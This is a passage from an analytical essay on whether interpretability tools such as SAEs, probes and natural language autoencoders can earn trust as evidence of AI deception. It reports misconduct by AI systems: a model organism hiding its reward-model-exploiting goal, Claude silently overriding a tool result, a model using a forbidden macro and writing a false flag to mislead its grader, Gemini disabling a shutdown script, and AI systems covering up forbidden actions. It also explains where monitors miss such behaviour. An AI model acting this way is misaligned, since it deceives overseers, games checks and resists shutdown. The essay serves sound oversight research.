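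Researchers then need a way to tell a good heuristic explanation from a bad one. ARC proposes *surprise accounting*, which adds two amounts of surprise, both measured in bits. One bit is the surprise of correctly calling a coin toss. The first amount is the surprise in the explanation itself, meaning how many things in it just happened to be so. The second is how surprising the behaviour remains once someone accepts the explanation.

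ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. The circuit looks random, but its output is true for all 256 combinations of inputs.

| Explanation | Surprise in the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 bits |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 bits |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 bits |
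| The AND and OR gates are also swapped between the halves | 23 | 0 | 23 bits |

With no explanation, each of the 256 true results is as surprising as the outcome of a coin toss. An OR gate with random inputs gives true three quarters of the time, so noticing that the last gate is an OR reduces the surprise to log₂(1/0.75), or 0.415 bits, per result. The last explanation shows that the bottom half of the circuit always gives the opposite of the top half, so one of them is always true and the final OR must be true as well.

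The last explanation is a proof, but the method doesn't require one. The third explanation barely lowers the total. Its 15 extra bits help very little until someone notices the rest of the pattern, so a person or program searching for better explanations one step at a time could easily give up there.

A heuristic explanation does not give an overseer the guarantee that makes a proof kernel valuable, because the claim can be false even when the explanation is accepted. The explanation could miss a hidden backdoor, for example, because nobody has pointed that structure out. ARC hopes to deal with this by searching thoroughly for structure, and by fitting the explanation alongside the model during training so that it captures how any backdoor arose. But an explanation fitted by gradient descent is another trained instrument. Its score would be a better measure than an SAE's because it would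 count the explanation's complexity as well as its fit, but someone would still have to judge whether the search had been thorough enough.

### Estimating rare behaviour without samples

ARC has since obtained results for simple networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a network's average output without running any inputs through it. For example, if a single ReLU neuron's input follows a standard bell curve, a direct calculation gives its average output as 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. For a whole network, the researchers start with a description of how the inputs are distributed and calculate approximately how each layer changes it. The description includes averages, how pairs of values vary together and, for more accuracy, how far the distribution departs from a bell curve.

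In networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, this method was more accurate than sampling for the same amount of computation, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. The advantage grew for rarer events, which are where the SAE certificate is weakest. If an event happens on one input in a million, 10,000 samples will probably contain no examples of it, but a calculation based on the distribution can still estimate how often it occurs.

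The networks were mostly untrained, with random parameters, which suits a method that assumes there is little structure to find. The method also needs an exact description of the inputs and of what counts as a loss. Wu and colleagues suggest board games, formal mathematics and simulated physical environments, where both are available. No such description exists for the conversations people will have with a language model.

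### "This feature represents deception" is not yet a theorem

All these results are about exactly defined quantities, such as a network's accuracy at finding the largest number, the difference between two outputs or an average loss. Gross and colleagues say their method can handle any aspect of performance "for which we have a formal specification". There is no agreed specification for the claim that a feature represents deception, and the obvious candidates all replace this problem with another difficult one.

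One candidate for a formal claim about a deception feature is that it is active on a text if and only if the model is being deceptive there. A computer could check this for a fixed list of labelled texts by running the model on each. The result would be a theorem about the labels, and someone would still have to decide which texts to label as deceptive. A second candidate is causal, for instance that removing the feature stops the model from deceiving people. Stating this precisely requires a definition of a deceptive output and a rule for which inputs and which ways of removing the feature count. A third is that the feature is active when the model believes one thing and says another. This would require a formula for belief, which researchers were hoping to get from interpretability.

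There is no definition of deception for experts to examine, which is a more basic problem than the one mathematicians have with formal statements. Lean's library, for example, already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had examined. AI systems that write millions of lines of proof don't solve this problem, since they need a statement before they can start.

Interpretability researchers do not agree on how to infer a mechanism from observations. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares the field with neuroscience, finds similar bottlenecks in both, and proposes five principles for making these inferences more rigorous. Such principles could make a claim about deception precise enough to test, but they would not by themselves turn it into a condition on the model's numbers.

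Overseers can sometimes avoid the problem by asking for a proof about a model's outputs, which doesn't require deciding what any feature represents. For example, they might ask for a proof that, for every input in a defined set, the model assigns less than a 1% probability to a listed command that deletes its own logs. That claim is exact, but it would cover only the commands someone had thought to list.

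## Without a kernel, what evidence can earn trust, and for which jobs?

Nobody has a formula for deception, so no kernel can check an instrument's readings of it. Most scientific instruments can't be checked that way either. People trust a blood test because it has performed well, although nobody has mathematically proved that it works. Some of the same kinds of evidence are available for probes, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and natural language autoencoders (NLAs).

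### Calibration and track record

To calibrate an instrument, people compare its readings with a standard they know independently. A thermometer maker can put a thermometer in melting ice and mark the level as 0 degrees. This works because anyone can recognise melting ice without a thermometer.

Calibration becomes circular when nobody can recognise the target without the instrument. The sociologist Harry Collins called this the *experimenters' regress*. His best-known example began in 1969, when the physicist Joseph Weber announced that large aluminium bars had picked up gravitational waves. Other groups built similar detectors and found nothing. A good detector would find the waves if they were there, but whether they were there was the question in dispute. Collins argued that experiments alone could not settle such a dispute, and that scientists also relied on social judgements about who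 was competent. The philosopher Allan Franklin replied that physicists had ordinary scientific reasons for rejecting Weber's results, including tests with artificial pulses.

Overseers have a similar problem with evaluation awareness, because nobody can observe directly whether a model believes it is being tested.

Physicists reduced their problem in two ways. They put fake signals into their detectors to test whether their analysis would find them. In 2010 a few people at the LIGO observatory did this in secret, and their colleagues found the signal and drafted a paper about it before learning that it was fake. Physicists also built detectors thousands of kilometres apart, so that a passing lorry could not disturb both. Interpretability researchers have versions of both methods.

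The philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek offer a more general account of trust, which they call *computational reliabilism*. They developed it for computer simulations, which are often too complicated for anyone to follow step by step. In their view, people can be justified in believing a simulation's result without understanding how the program reached it, provided that the simulation is a reliable process, meaning one that gives correct results most of the time. They list four sources of evidence for reliability, and trained instruments have some of each:

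- *Verification and validation* check that a program does its calculations correctly and that its results match the real system. Users can verify an NLA's reconstruction error, but they have no measurements of a model's beliefs to compare with its text.
- *Robustness* means that results survive reasonable changes in method. Many SAE features fail this test because they change with the random seed.
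- *A history of successes and failures* is slowly building up. It includes the NLA explanations that led Anthropic to mistranslated training data. But this history is biased, because a miss that nobody discovers never enters it.
- *Expert knowledge* helps modellers judge a weather simulation, since they know the physics of the atmosphere. Interpretability has no agreed theory of what an activation should contain.

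Computational reliabilism therefore only partly fits trained instruments. It explains why someone may rely on an NLA without understanding its parameters, but it requires a success rate for the job in question. If an NLA is usually right about a text's topic and often wrong about its details, we still can't infer how often it is right about what the model believes.

### Models with planted behaviours

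Researchers create cases with a known answer by training a model to have a hidden behaviour and asking auditors to find it. They call this kind of model a *model organism*. The NLA explanations that named a fictional study came from one such model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5.

Its makers first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. (A reward model is an AI system that scores another model's answers during training.) Some preferences were harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, but others were harmful, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. The makers then trained the model to act on 47 of the preferences and to conceal why. Auditors succeed if they discover that the model knowingly exploits errors in reward models.

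Human teams first tried this in 2025. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a team with only ordinary access to the model failed to discover its hidden goal. Researchers who already knew the goal then compared eight techniques and found that searching the training data and examining SAE features worked best. They also had some success without looking inside the model, by getting it to play other characters that shared its knowledge but weren't inclined to hide it.

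The success of SAEs in audits depended on their training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe earlier work in which auditing agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the model organism's own data, but failed with one trained on text without the invented documents. The first SAE may have worked mainly as a complicated way of searching for incriminating documents. For their own audit, they therefore trained both an SAE and an NLA on general text only. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the auditing agent because it did not know about the original study.

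Agents with the NLA could find the root cause without access to the training data. In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, applied the NLA across the response and found explanations describing the behaviour as an instance of known reward-model biases. The SAE had features for individual quirks, including chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. It did not reliably help in any version of the audit. The NLA did not significantly increase the number of quirks the agents found.

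The NLA's value also depended on what else the agents could use. Some agents could search the text from the model's first stage of training, which contained the invented documents. They often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately, so the NLA gave them no advantage. These agents even did better than agents that could search all the training data. The latter seem to have assumed that the problem came from later training, and mostly looked there.

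These results are good evidence that an NLA can bring a concealed fact to an auditor's attention, but much weaker evidence of how often it would. All the runs audit one model organism, and because that model does conceal something, they can't show how often an agent would accuse a harmless model. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals, which earlier rules had undervalued. They tuned the rules on 22 reports that two of them had graded by hand, then applied the same rules to every run. This is reasonable, but the change could raise the scores of agents with an NLA the most.

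A planted behaviour may also differ from a natural one. *AI Safety at the Frontier* points out that training taught this model specifically to hide its objective, and that the invented documents make the root cause easier to find. In a real model, bad behaviour might come from many small influences, with no single document to find. Physicists had the same problem with artificial pulses, which test a detector only if they resemble the waves it is meant to find.

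Networks with known circuits give a more exact test, because researchers know every step of the calculation. Researchers have used them to find false hypotheses that pass causal scrubbing. But these networks are tiny, and nobody has built one that deceives people in the way a large language model might.

### Three tests of evaluation awareness

Researchers can't plant a belief in a model and be sure it is there, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran three tests on Claude Opus 4.6 to check whether an NLA's readings of evaluation awareness rise and fall when they should.

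For each transcript, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses and obtained an NLA explanation of each. A language model then judged whether each explanation referred to an evaluation. If any of the 50 did, the transcript counted as showing awareness. The difficult cases were explanations that described material typical of tests without saying that the model was being tested. "This is a safety evaluation context" counted, but a remark about the format of an Indian chemistry exam did not. Two of the researchers judged 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the language model on 97%.

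| What the researchers changed | Expected effect on the readings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| They compared 16 evaluations with ordinary use | Higher on evaluations | Above 5% of transcripts on 10 of the 16, compared with 4% for ordinary coding sessions |
| They added or subtracted a direction linked to being tested | Up when added, down when subtracted | As expected on all six evaluations |
| Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic | Lower on the new versions | Equal or lower on all 11, though several differences were within noise |

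On seven of the ten evaluations in the first row, no transcript contained written suspicion of a test. The realistic prompts in the third row kept the same task. For instance, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just run the measurement in the lab and wanted to identify the compound.

The 4% is uncertain because it represents only two transcripts out of 50, both of them conversations about designing evaluations. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation with a reading of 6% might be no different from ordinary use.

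Each test's result could also have another explanation. The first and third tests change the text, so an instrument that responded only to whether the text looked like a test would probably pass them. The second keeps the prompts the same, but the NLA may have been detecting the direction the researchers added rather than a belief produced by that direction. The three together are more convincing than any one alone, because a sceptic needs an explanation that covers all three.

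They support a claim about direction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say they have no evidence of calibration in the sense used for probabilities, where events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. If the NLA flags 20% of the transcripts from an evaluation, the model did not necessarily believe it was being tested in 20% of them.

The 50-token rule shows why. Suppose each token independently has a 0.5% chance of an explanation that mentions an evaluation. With 50 tokens, the chance of at least one such explanation is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰, or about 22%. With 200 tokens it is about 63%, even though the model's beliefs are the same and the researchers have only chosen a different number of tokens. The readings are therefore useful for comparing evaluations measured in the same way, but not for saying how suspicious a model is.

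The blackmail test gave a rare chance to look for misses, because the model sometimes wrote down its suspicion. The NLA flagged fewer transcripts than a reader of the model's own words did, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response several thousand tokens long. But even the explanations for tokens next to the written suspicion did not mention it, and the researchers leave the reason to future work. If an NLA can miss a suspicion that the model has just written down, its failure to report one that the model has not written down is weak evidence that there is none.

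### Agreement between methods

Two instruments that agree are more convincing than one if they wouldn't both make the same mistake. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic investigated why it sometimes ignored the results of its tools. In one example, a user asked it to run code to solve an arithmetic problem. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude answered 491 and did not mention the conflict.

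The NLA explanations suggested that Claude had worked out 491 in advance and used that number. They also mentioned deception, but only at the token where Claude gave its answer. The researchers concluded that Claude had noticed the discrepancy but had not been planning to deceive anyone. They then made an *attribution graph*, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributed to the answer. A feature for numbers ending in 91, active while Claude read the question, contributed more than a feature for numbers ending in 92, which came from the tool's result.

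The graph supports the claim that Claude had calculated the answer in advance. It is much weaker evidence about whether Claude meant to deceive, so the agreement covers only part of the explanation.

Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when they fail for different reasons. Suppose two methods each miss 10% of deceptive models. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss about 1% of deceptive models. If they miss the same models, the second method adds nothing and the figure stays at 10%.

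NLAs and SAEs both learn to rebuild activations from the same model, so they can share a blind spot even though they look very different. This seems to have happened with the model organism, where neither found the central idea at a later layer. Methods that use other evidence are less likely to miss the same things. For example, we could search the training data or ask the model afterwards whether it thought it was in a test, and neither method depends on the choice of layer. The model's answer is useful only if the model is honest, though, and the question might prompt it to notice clues it had missed.

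Researchers need cases with known answers to find out how often two methods miss the same cases. Agreement between the methods can extend the evidence from planted behaviours but can't replace that evidence.

### How many successes are enough?

Suppose an instrument misses a fraction *p* of deceptive cases. If the cases are independent, the chance that it catches all of *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a miss rate of 0.1% and 2,995 cases, this is

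0.999²⁹⁹⁵ ≈ 0.05

An instrument with a miss rate of 0.1% or more has at most a 5% chance of getting through about 3,000 cases without a miss. A run of that length without a miss therefore supports a miss rate below 0.1% at 95% confidence. A run of 300 cases without a miss supports only a rate below 1%, and a run of 30 only a rate below about 10%. If the instrument misses one case, supporting a rate below 0.1% takes about 4,740 cases.

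Only deceptive cases count toward an instrument's miss rate, because it can't miss deception in an honest transcript. The cases also have to be independent, which is hard to arrange. Three thousand lies from one model organism may be strong evidence about that model, but for predicting whether the instrument will work on a new model, they are closer to one case than to 3,000. If a detector had caught all 13 of the models that Cooney and colleagues trained to lie, that would show only that its miss rate across models of that kind is below about 21%.

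The limit also applies only to cases like those in the test. Nobody can draw a random sample of the ways future models might deceive people, so no number of planted lies can establish a miss rate for all of them. Even a good calibration can stop being valid when developers change the target model or train it against the instrument.

### Leads and clearances

How much this matters depends on what an overseer wants to use a reading for. A reading can be a *lead*, which points to where people should look, or a *clearance*, which is a finding that nothing is wrong.

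Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos Preview produced a typical lead. The model had to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway, and set a variable at the top of the script to indicate that it hadn't. The NLA explanations described the variable as a way to mislead whatever graded the work. Anyone can check the script for the macro and the false statement. The motive is harder to confirm, but people can investigate it with other prompts and methods.

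Someone who receives a clearance has nothing comparable to check. They can search again, but if they find nothing, they only have another clearance. Trust in a clearance therefore depends entirely on the instrument's miss rate, which is the number researchers know least about.

The same instrument can be good for finding leads and almost useless for showing that a model has no hidden goal. If an instrument found a fifth of hidden goals and never raised a false alarm, any auditor would want to use it for leads. But if auditors thought there was a 10% chance that a model had a hidden goal, and the instrument found nothing, the chance would fall only to about 8%.

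Google DeepMind bases its programme on this distinction. Its interpretability team says that the field is good at qualitative insights, including unexpected ones, but weak at being complete or precise, so the team aims for "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". Suppose a model introduces a security flaw into the code that monitors it. Developers need to know whether the model was scheming or confused, because scheming calls for an alarm and confusion for a repair. To find out, they need enough evidence about that one event, but they don't have to show that the model would never scheme.

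People can sometimes clear a model of a single act. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a case in which Gemini was solving maths problems, learned that it would be shut down before finishing, and sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction came first. When they told it that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied. The investigation required no interpretability tools. Its result is much better evidence than a search that finds nothing, because it supports a specific innocent explanation, but it clears Gemini only of resisting shutdown in that setting.

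In practice, overseers can't entirely avoid clearances. Every transcript that a monitor doesn't flag is in effect cleared, unless someone reviews it for another reason. A developer who releases a model after an audit has decided that the audit found nothing serious enough to stop the release. Calling an instrument a source of leads is accurate only if the absence of a flag or finding doesn't influence these decisions.

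### What developers and critics conclude

Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on a long-term plan to understand models completely by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. In December 2026, Lindsey reported that the team now gives more weight to research that should help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't put into words, and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and have tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" at the time.

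These two kinds of work need different levels of trust. Investigators start with an event that has already happened and can test each explanation against it. Monitoring has to catch events that nobody knows about yet, so it depends much more on the miss rate. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), published the day before Anthropic's update, says that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness is poorly understood.

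Google DeepMind's programme also includes monitoring, in which probes that need little compute run first and slower investigations examine whatever they flag. The team values interpretability partly because its methods should fail for different reasons from behavioural tests. For example, developers can make a test more realistic, but a better model may still recognise it as a test. Suppressing the model's awareness of the test has different weaknesses, so using both methods protects against more mistakes.

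Neel Nanda, one of the people behind that programme, has argued against relying on interpretability to find deception. The usual argument for it, which Nanda once accepted, is that a deceptive AI can fake what it says much more easily than it can fake its internal processes. Nanda now thinks that people who argue this hold behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability doesn't meet either. Interpretability tools leave part of each activation unexplained, and overlapping concepts are hard to separate. To show that a model contains no deceptive mechanism, researchers would also have to know that they hadn't missed one, and nobody can say whether understanding 90% or 99.9% of the model would be enough.

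Nobody is close to understanding a model well enough to run only the parts they understand and leave out the rest. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, this approach could turn the search for hidden mechanisms into an engineering problem, but the rebuilt version might still carry information that nobody had noticed. Nanda concludes that interpretability should be one of several imperfect layers of defence. He doubts that any current method, including behavioural testing, can reliably safeguard a system much smarter than people.

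Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, examine 21 laws, guidelines and other documents on AI, and argue that many call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives. Behavioural tests can't provide this evidence, because a model that hides an objective during testing produces the same test results as a model without one. They think behavioural evidence is adequate for other claims, such as limits on bias or the presence of a capability.

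This is a strong argument for looking inside models. Two models that behave identically in every test may still have different activations, so an instrument that reads activations might tell them apart. The argument doesn't show that today's instruments can do this, and Seth and Sankarapu agree that interpretability is not yet mature enough to fill the gap by itself. As a modest step, they propose letting outside testers use probes, swap activations and compare models before and after training, under voluntary agreements with developers.

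Some of their evidence for probes has since weakened, including the 2025 deception probe, which did little better than guessing when Cooney and colleagues tried it on models trained to lie. A regulator that accepted such a probe as proof that a model wasn't deceptive would be replacing one inadequate clearance with another.

A more fundamental criticism is that the instruments may not be measuring anything real. *Reify This* (Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht, The Ideas Letter, 2026) accuses interpretability of *reification*, or treating an abstraction as if it were a thing. It compares interpretability to early intelligence research, in which psychologists used factor analysis, a method that summarises many correlated measurements with a few numbers, to turn people's scores on different tests into a single number called *g*. They then claimed that *g* caused the scores. But factor analysis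 will produce a summary of almost any set of data, including measurements of oak trees and boat speeds.

Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht regard an SAE as a modern form of factor analysis. The SAE finds recurring patterns, which researchers call concepts, and a language model names each one. In one of their examples, the automatic label for the phrase "Homer takes us on an epic journey" is "numeric values and related words". Psychologists at least had to interpret their factors themselves, whereas interpretability researchers have automated that step.

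The evidence supports much of this charge where researchers rely on scores and labels. SAEs trained on models with random parameters can get good interpretability scores, and a dictionary can rebuild every activation perfectly while containing the wrong concepts. The charge is weaker against interventions. In the essay's best-known example, Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and held it at a fixed strength, and Claude said that it was the bridge. A pattern that existed only in the researchers' summary would be unlikely to have such a specific effect. The essay treats this as a hand-picked example of control over a model instead of a real interpretation, and one case is little evidence about the millions of other features.

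Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend the opposite view in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They propose that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand, and argue that this makes how well an explanation fits a model a well-defined question. They also require an explanation to be falsifiable and to describe real causes inside the model, which is what the critics say is missing. But a question can be well defined before anyone can answer it, just as the existence of gravitational waves didn't make Weber's readings correct.
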